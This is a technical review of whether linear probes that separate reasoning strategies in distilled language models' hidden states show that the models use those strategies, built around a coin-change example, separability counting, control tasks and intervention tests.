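# Linear separability versus causal use of reasoning-strategy representations in language models

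## Distilled students, reasoning strategies and linear probes

In reasoning distillation, a language model called the student learns to solve problems by imitating the written solutions of a teacher, which is usually a larger model. Each solution follows a general procedure, its reasoning strategy, which is distinct from its wording and layout. To find out what a student has learned, researchers can examine its answers and also the vectors of numbers it computes while it works. If these vectors fall into separate groups, one for each strategy, a very simple classifier can predict the strategy from them. Researchers need different experiments to determine whether the student uses that information to solve problems.

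### Training on a teacher's solutions

The teacher first writes solutions to a large set of problems, and developers often discard those with wrong final answers. The student then trains on the rest by next-token prediction. Write $x$ for a problem and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ for the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the teacher's solution. Training adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

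$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}).$$

Each term is small when the student assigns a high probability to the token that the teacher wrote next. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek used this method to fine-tune six open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, for two to three passes over 800,000 samples.

This loss does not refer to a strategy. A student can lower it by learning the teacher's procedure, which makes the next step predictable, or by learning regularities of the text, such as stock phrases, the order of the parts and the usual length. On problems like those in the training set, the two can be hard to tell apart. Training also differs from use, which is the starting point of *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025). During training, the student always continues text that the teacher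 wrote. Afterwards, it continues its own text on new problems and may revert to its behavior from before distillation.

### Two ways to count coins

A small hypothetical case will serve throughout. A student has trained on solutions to one kind of problem: given a set of coin values and an amount, find the smallest number of coins that add up to the amount. Some of the teacher's solutions are greedy. They take the largest coin that fits, subtract it, and repeat. The others use dynamic programming, which builds the best answer for an amount from the best answers for smaller amounts. If $f(a)$ is the smallest number of coins that make $a$, then $f(0)=0$ and

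$$f(a) = 1 + \min_{c \le a} f(a-c),$$

where $c$ runs over the coin values.

With coins 1, 5 and 10 and the amount 17, the greedy algorithm takes 10, 5, 1 and 1, and dynamic programming also gives four coins. With coins 1, 3 and 4 and the amount 6, the greedy algorithm takes three coins: 4, 1 and 1. Dynamic programming finds the correct minimum of two because it has already computed that one coin makes 3, so $f(6)=1+f(3)=2$, where $f(n)$ is the fewest coins that make $n$.

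A simple test determines when the two procedures can disagree. Cai (2008), in *Canonical Coin Systems for Change-Making Problems*, calls a set of coins canonical if greedy uses the fewest coins possible for every amount. For three coins $1, c_2, c_3$ with $c_3 = qc_2 + r$, where $r$ is the remainder, greedy fails on some amount exactly when $0 < r < c_2 - q$. Coins 1, 5 and 10 have $r=0$, so the two procedures give the same count for every amount. Coins 1, 3 and 4 have $q=1$ and $r=1$, and $0<1<2$, so greedy fails on some amount. By a bound that Cai takes from earlier work, the smallest such amount lies strictly between $c_3+1=5$ and $c_2+c_3=7$, so it is 6.

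A problem is diagnostic if two strategies lead to different final answers on it. Problems with coins 1, 5 and 10 are never diagnostic, so a perfect score on them would not show which strategy the student used. The written solution helps somewhat, but it can mislead. A student could label its solution dynamic programming, draw up a table of amounts from 1 to 6, and fill in each entry by taking the largest coin that fits. The solution would look like the teacher's dynamic programming, but its last entry would be 3, the greedy answer.

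The amount 6 with coins 1, 3 and 4 is also a stock counterexample to the greedy method. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) prints a reasoning trace in which a model uses this case to reject greedy, so a real student might have memorised it. A real experiment would need less familiar coins, which the test above makes easy to find. For example, with coins 1, 7 and 10 and the amount 14, greedy gives five coins and dynamic programming gives two.

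### How much of the teacher's form carries function

Experiments with altered training text suggest that students can learn much of the form of a teacher's reasoning by itself. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained copies of one 32-billion-parameter model on 4,618 teacher solutions, intact or altered. The model averaged 56.7% on four mathematics benchmarks before this training and 66.3% after training on intact solutions. Training on solutions with wrong answers still raised the average to 63.1%, but training on correct solutions with all their steps shuffled left it at 56.1%. The order of the steps therefore mattered much more than whether they led to a correct answer, which is evidence against the student copying only vocabulary. But a student can also learn the vocabulary without becoming more accurate. After training on solutions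 with two thirds of the steps deleted, the student used words typical of reasoning, such as "wait" and "alternatively", 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, while its accuracy fell to 53.5%.

In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) constructed synthetic solutions that replicated the stylistic patterns of successful reasoning. Student models trained on these performed about as well as those trained on real solutions, and performance rose even when the synthetic solutions led to wrong answers.

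Other evidence favours the view that distillation transfers something more specific. Liu and colleagues computed how probable each sentence that distilled students wrote on new problems was under the teacher and under the student before distillation. Many sentences were much more probable under the teacher, and such sentences correlated with correct answers. This counts against the view that students simply revert to their earlier behaviour, though a student can learn to write "let me build a table" from the teacher without learning to fill the table in. The link between resembling the teacher and succeeding is also weak in some cases. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares a distilled coding agent with its teacher and finds that the student acquired the teacher's whole repertoire of actions, but its successful runs shared only slightly more of the teacher's tool signatures than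 its failed runs did (0.204 versus 0.193).

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) make the most direct case for mimicry in their cognitive study, *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* They gave arithmetic, logic and commonsense problems to 14 models: DeepSeek-R1 and a sister model as teachers, the six DeepSeek students, and six comparison models without the distillation. They then correlated the length of each model's reasoning with the time people take to solve the same problems. The correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.53 on average for the comparison models and 0.34 for the students. The students matched the teacher's overall spread of lengths, but their longer reasoning did not fall on the same problems as the teacher's.

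Hu and colleagues interpret this as distillation overwriting what the students could do before, but their comparison doesn't support that much. Five of their six comparison models are instruction-tuned siblings of the models that DeepSeek fine-tuned, chosen to control for chat training, so the comparison is not a strict before and after. The students were also more accurate on average, at 90.0% against 85.7%. Length is a crude measure of procedure, since a student could run dynamic programming faithfully and pad every line. Still, a student can evidently reproduce the teacher's profile in its written output without the teacher's pattern of effort, which is reason enough to examine the students' internal representations.

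### Hidden states

A language model processes text in layers. At layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, it computes a hidden state $h_t^{(\ell)}$, a vector of $d$ numbers, from the previous layer's vectors at position $t$ and earlier positions. It then computes the probabilities for the next token from the top layer's hidden state at the last position. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the six DeepSeek students, has 28 layers and $d = 3{,}584$, according to *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025). A 1,000-token solution therefore has 28,000 hidden states.

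An experimenter has to choose which token position to probe, and the choice affects what a result can mean. At the last token of the problem, the student has written nothing yet, so strategy information in that state can come only from the problem or from the student's preparation for what follows. Halfway through a solution, the state also reflects what the student has already written. If it has just written "fill in the table", a probe should be able to recover the strategy. Published work uses both positions. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reads the last token of the input. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reads the end of each reasoning step, for instance to recover whether the step adds, subtracts or multiplies.

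Suppose the coin student solves several hundred problems and the experimenter keeps one hidden state from each, always at the same layer and the same kind of position. The states from greedy solutions make up one strategy cluster and the states from dynamic programming another. The mean of the greedy cluster, with $N_G$ states in it, is

$$\mu_G = \frac{1}{N_G}\sum_{i \in G} h_i,$$

and $\mu_D$ is the same average for dynamic programming. The difference $\mu_D - \mu_G$ points from the centre of one cluster to the centre of the other. It is the simplest guess at how the student represents the choice.

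The clusters may have existed in the student before it was trained on the teacher, so studies need to check whether distillation produced them. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) gives an example involving attention, the weighting by which a model draws on earlier tokens. The correlation between a teacher's and a student's rankings of a solution's sentences by attention was already 0.70 before distillation and rose to 0.78 afterward.

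### Linear probes and linear separability

A linear probe is a classifier that takes one hidden state and returns the probability of a label. In the notation of *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026), with the indices for layer and position dropped, it is

$$\hat{f}(h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

For the coin student, $\hat f(h)$ could be the probability that the solution uses dynamic programming. The experimenter fits the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to labelled hidden states and leaves the student unchanged. The probe predicts dynamic programming when $w^\top h + b > 0$. Its boundary is therefore flat: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in 3,584.

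Two sets of hidden states are linearly separable if some flat boundary puts all of one set on one side and all of the other set on the other. With labels $s_i = +1$ for dynamic programming and $s_i = -1$ for greedy, this means that some $w$ and $b$ satisfy

$$s_i\,(w^\top h_i + b) > 0 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Linear separability is a weak condition on a small sample in a space with thousands of dimensions. In $d$ dimensions, any $d+1$ points in general position are linearly separable under every possible labelling. Five hundred hidden states of 3,584 numbers each would almost certainly be separable by strategy, even if the strategy labels were assigned at random. Researchers therefore report a probe's accuracy on held-out examples, and a label is decodable only if a probe can predict it on those examples.

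Testing on held-out data rules out boundaries that separate the training examples by accident, but it does not identify the property that the probe has found. A probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual precaution, a control task that assigns random labels to word types to measure how much memorising alone can achieve. A probe can also score well by detecting another property that coincides with the labels. Sahoo and colleagues probed a 14-billion-parameter model for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning and reached 100% held-out accuracy at layer 32 of 40. However, they had drawn each type of reasoning from its own benchmark, and a probe for the name of the benchmark also reached 100%. Because the two sets of labels coincided completely, the score could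 not show whether the probe had detected the type of reasoning or the benchmark.

A probe of the coin student could be misread in the same way. If the teacher used a greedy algorithm for coins worth 1, 5 and 10 and dynamic programming for coins worth 1, 3 and 4, the probe could succeed by detecting the coins rather than the strategy. To rule this out, the experimenter needs examples of both strategies on the same problems.

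### Decodable, used to select, used to execute

Even with the same problems in both clusters, high held-out accuracy supports only the claim that the strategy is decodable. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* states, "Decodability alone is a correlational claim."

A stronger claim is that the student uses the information to select a procedure. Something in the hidden state at the end of the problem would then make the student start a table rather than take the largest coin. Another claim is that the student uses the information to execute the steps. The hidden state midway through the solution, at the amount 5, would then help determine whether the next operation looks up smaller amounts or subtracts a coin.

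The representation might affect which strategy the student selects without controlling how the student executes it. It might determine only the first line, because the text so far is enough for the student to continue. Or it might determine the layout of a table while another part of the computation fills in the numbers, as with the neat table that ends in 3. Errors can likewise occur in either selection or execution. A student that starts with dynamic programming and then gets $f(5)$ wrong has selected one strategy and executed it badly.

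Causal use, in either sense, is a claim about interventions. Let $S$ be the strategy information in the hidden state and $Y$ the solution that the student writes. The experimenter holds the problem $x$ fixed, sets $S$ to one value and then to the other, and compares

$$P\big(Y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(S=\text{greedy})\big) \quad\text{with}\quad P\big(Y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(S=\text{dynamic programming})\big).$$

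The operator $\mathrm{do}$, from causal inference, marks a value that the experimenter sets rather than one that merely occurs. The problem must stay the same because it influences both $S$ and $Y$. For example, unusual coins may make the student more likely to use dynamic programming and also change the answer, in which case $S$ and $Y$ would vary together even if $S$ had no effect on $Y$.

The two distributions must differ in the way that the meaning of the information predicts, since a large enough disturbance to a hidden state will change almost any output. For example, with coins 1, 3 and 4 and the amount 6, a switch from dynamic programming to greedy should produce a correctly executed greedy solution with three coins, not an incoherent answer.

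Probe accuracy is a poor predictor of the result of such an experiment. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, the tokens covering the objects influenced the model's output, although probes could barely recover the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from these tokens, but the tokens had no causal influence on the output.

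## Why hidden states cluster by strategy

Next-token prediction rewards a student model for learning its teacher's procedure, which is a reason to expect the student's hidden states to encode the strategy. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, found evidence consistent with this. They built a benchmark of algorithmic tasks, including sorting, grid pathfinding and linear equations, on which a program can parse each solution and identify its strategy. They could decode the strategy from the base model's hidden states before any training meant to separate the strategies.

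Training also rewards a model for learning regularities in the text, so hidden states will separate by properties such as numbered steps, a habit of asking questions, or the topic of the problem. Two studies from 2026 used data in which such properties coincide with strategy, but one interprets its clusters as internalised reasoning and the other as format alone.

### Eight specialist students

In *MIND*, Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026) wanted to distill several ways of reasoning into one small model. They wrote eight prompts for their teacher model, Qwen3-235B, one for each "perspective": formal symbolic, intuitive, decomposition into sub-goals, planning, analogy, Socratic self-questioning, contrast between candidate answers, and counterfactual. They had the teacher solve mathematics problems under all eight prompts and kept 497 problems with eight correct solutions each. To analyze hidden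 states, they trained eight specialist students, one per perspective.

Cui and colleagues then trained an encoder, a separate network that compresses each specialist's last-layer hidden states into short vectors. They used a Dirichlet process mixture model as the prior on these vectors, which assumes that they come from a set of clusters and infers the number of clusters from the data. In a t-SNE plot, which arranges points on a page so that close neighbours stay close, the eight specialists formed eight compact groups with clear gaps between them. The researchers read this as "the internalization of underlying mechanisms rather than surface-level template memorization".

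The plot compares eight networks, and every point in the Socratic group comes from the Socratic specialist, so the plot can't separate the effect of perspective from the effect of network. Fine-tuning copies of a model on different texts changes their weights in different ways, and any consistent difference in weights can shift the hidden states. The paper doesn't include a control in which eight students are trained on the same perspective with different random seeds and analyzed in the same way. If those students also formed eight groups, the groups would reflect differences between networks. Even if the control ruled this out, the result would concern eight students with one perspective each, whereas the coin student is a single network that has to choose between two strategies.

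The authors also fitted the encoder to the same states it displays, under a prior that favours clusters. They do not give its training objective or report how it performs on held-out states. t-SNE can also exaggerate the gaps between groups. The plot therefore doesn't establish that the original hidden states are linearly separable. A linear probe on held-out states could have tested this directly.

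The choice of layer matters most. The last layer's hidden state $h$ feeds the next-token probabilities almost directly. Let $u_v$ be the model's output vector for token $v$. Leaving normalisation aside, the probability of $v$ is proportional to $\exp(u_v^\top h)$, so for any two tokens $a$ and $b$

$$\log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = (u_a-u_b)^\top h.$$

Suppose one specialist tends to begin its lines with "Step" and another with "Why". With $a$ = "Step" and $b$ = "Why", the right-hand side is positive for the one specialist and negative for the other. The flat boundary $(u_a-u_b)^\top h=0$ then separates their states, and it would do so even if both specialists carried out exactly the same algebra. (This assumes that they share the output vectors. They should if they started from one base model, since the training settings in the appendix adapt only the attention and feed-forward layers.)

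The eight prompts make differences of this kind very likely. The decomposition prompt requires numbered steps, the planning prompt requires a plan followed by an execution and an answer, and the Socratic prompt requires explicit questions such as "What is known?" Some perspectives, such as analogy, do require a different procedure, but each also has its own layout. Cui and colleagues show that the teacher's written solutions form separate groups by perspective before any student is trained on them. A student that learned only to reproduce those texts would also have separate last-layer states, so the clusters cannot rule out template memorisation, although Cui and colleagues say they do.

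The paper, including its appendix, reports no interventions on the clusters. Its ablations remove parts of the training method and track the training loss and accuracy. No experiment tests whether editing a hidden state, or moving one towards another cluster, changes the solution.

The accuracy gains are a separate matter, because they belong to a different model. The final student trains on several perspectives at once. An auxiliary network gives more weight to the perspectives on which the student's loss is lower, and an extra loss term pushes the answers from different perspectives towards agreement. For the student Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues report these accuracies in percent:

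| Benchmark | Before distillation | Specialists (average) | Combined student |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 77.20 | 80.60 | 82.63 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 92.36 | 92.00 | 94.92 |
| SVAMP (mathematics) | 90.33 | 92.33 | 94.31 |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.45 | 81.05 | 83.98 |
| StrategyQA (commonsense) | 68.68 | 66.67 | 70.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 30.30 | 20.20 | 41.10 |

The combined student improves on all six benchmarks. The specialists, whose states form the clean clusters, do worse than the original model on all three benchmarks outside mathematics, and the two other base models show the same pattern. Clean clusters can therefore occur alongside worse reasoning. The combined student's gains could come from training on several solutions to each problem, from the weighting or from the agreement term, none of which requires the student to use a cluster.

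The paper also places the combined student's hidden states on the map of specialist clusters. States from mathematics problems lie nearer the symbolic cluster and states from commonsense questions nearer the intuitive one, which the paper interprets as the student choosing a strategy to suit the task. But mathematics problems are full of symbols, so their hidden states might lie near those of symbolic text whichever strategy the student then uses.

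### Three benchmarks and one label

Sahoo and colleagues deliberately studied this kind of confound. They probed Qwen3-14B, whose hidden states have 5,120 dimensions, for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. They took 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, using LogiQA 2.0 (formal logic questions) for deduction, ARC-Challenge (science questions) for induction, and αNLI (finding the hypothesis that best explains two observations) for abduction. Their prompts all end with the same words, so the state at the last input token initially holds nothing specific to the problem. Attention brings in information about the problem layer by layer, so probe accuracy rose from near chance in the early layers to its perfect score at layer 32.

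The paper's best argument that the probe detected the benchmark is that its predictions always matched the labels, which were benchmark names. These names are imperfect labels for the reasoning, since ARC questions may call for a mixture of reasoning types, so the predictions of a probe for the reasoning itself should sometimes differ from them. The number of answer options cannot fully explain the result, because the probe remained nearly perfect on LogiQA and ARC alone, which both have four options. Those two benchmarks still differ in vocabulary, syntax and subject.

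Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the format information. They used ridge regression to predict each hidden state from the problem's benchmark, its number of options and the length of the model's response, and kept the residual, the part the regression did not predict. A probe on the residuals scored about 33.5%, against 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that format explained the entire separation.

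That conclusion doesn't follow, because the benchmark was identical to the label. Write the average hidden state for benchmark $s$ as

$$\bar h_s = m + a_s + b_s,$$

where $m$ is common to all problems, $a_s$ is the contribution of format and $b_s$ is the contribution of the reasoning type. The regression has one indicator variable per benchmark, so it estimates the whole of $\bar h_s$ and subtracts it. What remains has the same mean for every benchmark, except for a small remainder that ridge regression leaves because it penalises large coefficients. Linear probes fail when the class means are equal, by a theorem that belongs with concept erasure. The score would therefore drop to chance if $b_s$ were zero, and it would also drop to chance if $b_s$ were large. If the coin student had used dynamic programming only for coins 1, 3 and 4, regressing out the coins would likewise have deleted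 any representation of dynamic programming.

The paper acknowledges that the procedure may remove genuine signal and suggests regressing out only the option count and response length. That would still leave the difference in vocabulary.

One of the paper's figures also looks wrong. It reports that a classifier given only the number of options reached 33.3%. But αNLI has two options and the other benchmarks have four, so such a classifier can identify all 250 αNLI problems. If it assigns the remaining 500 to a single class, it gets another 250 right, for $500/750 = 66.7\%$. Guessing also gives 33.3%, so that score cannot support the claim that the option count is an easily exploited cue, although the claim is correct.

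To study behaviour, Sahoo and colleagues compared the model's written solutions with short descriptions of deduction, induction and abduction. They embedded both with the model's last-layer states and assigned each solution to the most similar description. The assignments matched the benchmark's labels in 42.5% of cases, from which they inferred that the model reasons in largely the same way regardless of the label. The measure is noisy, because a solution can be deductive without resembling a description of deduction, but agreement was still above the 33.3% expected by chance. If they scored all 750 solutions, the standard error at chance is about 1.7 percentage points, so the difference is more than five standard errors.

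Their last test was an intervention. They added the difference between two cluster means to the hidden states at layer 32 while the model generated its solution, a technique known as steering, and repeated this with 20 random directions of the same size. The targeted direction corrected 40.0% of previously wrong answers and the random directions corrected 31.7% on average. With 5 of the 20 random directions doing at least as well as the targeted one, the p-value is

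$$p = \frac{5+1}{20+1} \approx 0.286.$$

The random directions are a valuable control, which most earlier steering studies lacked, according to the paper. But this test could hardly have detected an effect. It used at most 15 problems, so each problem was worth at least 6.7 points and the 8.3-point gap amounts to little more than one problem. With 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is $1/21 \approx 0.048$, so the targeted direction had to beat all of them to pass the usual 5% threshold. The steering vector was also a difference between benchmark means, so it included differences in format between the benchmarks, and a vector without them might behave differently.

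Whether Qwen3-14B represents the type of reasoning therefore remains open.

### Separation comes cheaply in high dimensions

Clean separation is partly an effect of dimension. A small sample is separable under any labelling, and in 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how this changes as the sample grows. Let $C(p,N)$ be the number of ways to divide $p$ points in $N$ dimensions into two classes that a hyperplane through the origin can separate. Cover assumed that the points are in general position, meaning that any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent.

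Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Each separable division of the first $p$ points extends to at least one separable division of $p+1$ points, because a separating hyperplane puts the new point on one side or the other. It extends to two if some separating hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point, since a tiny tilt then moves the point to either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for $C(p,N-1)$ of the divisions. Hence

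$$C(p+1,N) = C(p,N) + C(p,N-1),$$

which leads to

$$C(p,N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}.$$

A linear probe has an offset, so its boundary need not pass through the origin. The offset acts as one extra dimension, so $N=d+1$. For four points in a plane, no three on a line, $N=3$ and the formula gives $2(1+3+3)=14$ separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings in which opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ.

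The fraction of labellings that are separable is $C(p,N)/2^p$. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) notes that this fraction is 1 as long as $p \le N$ and exactly one half at $p=2N$. For a coin student with 3,584-dimensional hidden states, the halfway point comes at 7,170 examples. The fraction drops abruptly around that point, from about 98% at 7,000 examples to less than 0.01% at 7,500. Sahoo and colleagues' 750 states, with 5,120 numbers each, are far below the threshold.

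Real hidden states may not be in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, show that this assumption usually fails when data concentrate on a low-dimensional structure. They divide the structure into components and prove that the halfway point is twice the smallest number of dimensions that a component spans. If all the hidden states lay in a 30-dimensional subspace, the halfway point would be about 60 examples, and a random labelling of 750 would almost never be separable. Sahoo and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of their three groups at 20.6, 28.5 and 33.6, but these estimates don't establish that the states lie in such a small subspace, because intrinsic dimension describes a surface locally and a curved surface can span many more dimensions. Cover's count is therefore an upper limit on the number of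 separable labellings, and an experimenter can estimate how often random labellings of the actual states are separable by repeatedly shuffling the labels and refitting the probe.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed control tasks, the usual precaution against memorising, for an older language model called ELMo. Their main task was to predict the part of speech of each word from its hidden state. For the control task, they drew one of 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can succeed on this task only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined

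$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the more flexible one could have reached its score largely by memorising. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe used this information.

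An experimenter studying strategies has to decide what a probe could memorise in place of words. For the coin student, an obvious candidate is the set of coins, so the control task would give every solution that uses the same set the same random strategy label. Position in the solution is another candidate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a written solution will recover the correct answer when transplanted into another run. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe might only detect position. One of the paper's controls gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels did better than probes trained on the shuffled labels in all 50 comparisons, with an average AUROC margin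 of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind selectivity, that a representation cannot contain the answers to a random task. A hidden state that identifies a word already contains everything needed to look up a label that depends only on the word. The paper's prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on a random part-of-speech task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite.

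A confound is a more serious problem for strategy probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". The three-benchmark study is a counterexample. Suppose each of the 750 problems received its own random label. No probe could predict these labels on held-out problems, so control accuracy would be about 33.3% and selectivity about 66.7 points, the maximum for three equal classes. Yet the probe might be detecting only the benchmark. If each benchmark received a different random label instead, the probe would score 100% on the control task too. Selectivity would then be zero even if the model did represent the type of reasoning, because the benchmark and reasoning-type labels match one-to-one in the data. No reanalysis can solve this, so the experimenter needs different data.

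### The same problems, matched wording, unseen problem types

Better data would contain several strategies for the same problems. The training data for the eight specialists include eight solutions to every problem, but the layouts and the networks also differ. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, come closer by using one prompt format and one kind of task. They give a language model the code of a function on strings of digits and an output, and ask for inputs that produce that output. The model can work backwards through the function (derivation) or guess whole inputs and check them (enumeration). Another language model labels the strategy of each solution. Pang and Wang use 18 functions for training and hold out six for evaluation.

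Even here, strategy can correlate with features of the problem. After reinforcement learning on functions with several valid inputs, the model used derivation in 85% of its solutions to problems like those in training, but in fewer than half on three harder sets. A probe trained to distinguish all derivations from all enumerations could therefore score well by detecting long strings or unfamiliar functions. To avoid this, researchers can sample many solutions to each problem and keep only the problems on which both strategies occur.

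This pairing has a consequence for where the experimenter can probe. With the same prompt and the same weights, the hidden state at the last token of the problem is the same in every run. Chance enters only when the model samples a token, so the states of two solutions are identical until their texts diverge. Any later difference between them comes from the text written so far, which makes matched wording essential. Suppose the coin student writes a greedy solution and a dynamic programming solution to the same problem. Write the two hidden states as

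$$h_x^{G} = p_x + s_G + w_G, \qquad h_x^{D} = p_x + s_D + w_D,$$

with a part $p_x$ due to the problem, a part $s$ due to the strategy and a part $w$ due to the wording. This is a simplification, since the parts may interact. The difference is

$$h_x^{D}-h_x^{G} = (s_D-s_G)+(w_D-w_G).$$

If two solutions to the same problem also share the same wording, they differ only in strategy. To approximate this, the teacher could write both solutions in one template without naming the strategy, and the experimenter could record the hidden state at the end of a sentence that appears in both. The match will never be perfect, because in a coin-change problem greedy works down from the amount, while dynamic programming builds up from zero. A useful baseline is a classifier given only the words written so far. If it predicts the strategy as well as the probe does, the probe has not revealed anything beyond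 the visible text.

*Towards Generalizable Representations of Mathematical Strategies* (2026) compares embeddings of algebraic expressions with embeddings of the transition from one expression to the next. The expressions clustered by problem, even when they corresponded to similar operations, while the transitions overlapped across problems and grouped by type of operation. A plot of raw states may therefore mostly show differences between problems and hide a strategy signal that removing the problem's contribution could reveal.

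The probe must also work on problem types absent from its training data. Altabaa and Lafferty set two requirements for a strategy variable: changing it should change the strategy on a given problem, and a given value should mean the same strategy on related problems. A probe trained on one set of coins could satisfy neither and still score well on new problems with those coins. Testing it on sets of coins held out from training is stricter, and testing it on a different kind of problem is stricter still. For example, packing items of different values into a bag with a weight limit doesn't involve coins, but it also has a greedy solution and a dynamic programming solution. If a probe trained only on coin problems can distinguish the two strategies there, it cannot be relying on the coins.

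Testing on unseen problem types also allows probing before the student has written anything. The hidden state is then the same for every solution to a problem, so the label has to describe the problem, such as the share of 50 sampled solutions that use dynamic programming. The experimenter would train the probe to predict this share from the hidden state at the last token of coin problems, then test it on packing problems. Difficulty could still confound the result if the student tends to use dynamic programming on harder problems of both types, so for each strategy, the test set should include both easy and hard problems on which the student favours it.

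## How decodable information goes unused

A strategy probe that transfers from coin problems to packing problems shows that the student's hidden states contain the strategy in a general form, but the student may still not use it. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, measured the gap between what probes can decode and what models answer in eight language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They described engineering sketches as lists of shapes and coordinates and asked for the geometric relation between two shapes, such as parallel or tangent. Linear probes trained on thousands of labelled pairs reached macro-F1 scores of 0.683 to 0.725 on eight classes. (Macro-F1 combines precision and recall and averages over the classes. Guessing gives about 0.125.) When asked to name the relation for the same pairs, the models scored between 0.028 and 0.344. Mistral-7B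 answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time.

The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on labelled examples, while the models were given none. Correcting for the models' preference for certain labels raised the models' scores to between 0.142 and 0.380. Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on 400 labelled pairs. Those models' scores rose from 0.089–0.141 to 0.637–0.699, slightly above those of probes trained on the same pairs (0.611–0.627). Fine-tuning may have connected existing information to the output or created new information. Either way, before fine-tuning, a linear classifier could read relations from these models' hidden states that the models rarely expressed in their answers.

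Decodable information can go unused in at least five ways, which call for different experiments.

### Later layers do not read the direction

Suppose a later part of the model receives the hidden state $h$ only through a matrix of weights $W$, and the strategy information lies along a direction $v$. Moving the state by any amount $c$ along $v$ gives

$$W(h + cv) = Wh + c\,Wv.$$

If $Wv = 0$, the result is $Wh$ for every $c$. The directions with this property make up the null space of $W$.

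Two dimensions are enough for an example. Let $W = (2,\ 1)$ and $v = (1,-2)$, so that $Wv = 2 - 2 = 0$. Let the coin student's hidden state be $(2,1)$ on problem A and $(4,2)$ on problem B, plus $v$ for dynamic programming or minus $v$ for greedy. A probe computes $v^\top h$, and the later layer computes $Wh$:

| Problem | Strategy | Hidden state $h$ | Probe $v^\top h$ | Later layer $Wh$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
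| A | Dynamic programming | (3, −1) | 5 | 5 |
| A | Greedy | (1, 3) | −5 | 5 |
| B | Dynamic programming | (5, 0) | 5 | 10 |
| B | Greedy | (3, 4) | −5 | 10 |

The sign of the probe's score identifies the strategy without error, but the later layer's result depends only on the problem. The two states for each problem also have the same length, so a normalisation step that divides by length would not make the result depend on the strategy either.

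Null spaces can be large: an attention head that compresses 3,584 numbers into 128 must discard at least 3,456 dimensions. But a student has many heads and feed-forward networks above a typical middle layer, and the strategy goes entirely unused only if none of them is affected by $v$. In the middle of a network, it is therefore more plausible that later components use $v$ weakly than that they don't use it at all. Complete disuse is more plausible near the output, where few components remain.

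In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found a case near the model's output. They trained two-layer models on nested brackets of many types, where the model has to close the most recently opened bracket. In the harder versions of the task, a probe on the final hidden states explained 71% to 89% of the variation in nesting depth, yet removing the directions the probe used did not reduce accuracy. Removing the eight dimensions that best encoded the distance between brackets lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 48.5 points for eight random dimensions. The model evidently made little use of those eight dimensions, though it relied on much of the rest of the space. This is unsurprising, because a linear output layer that turns 64 numbers into scores for 42 tokens leaves at least 22 dimensions unused. The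 distance result is weaker than the depth result because the distance probe's predictions correlated only 0.35 with the true values. Other directions may also hold copies of the removed information, a problem that amnesic probing has to deal with.

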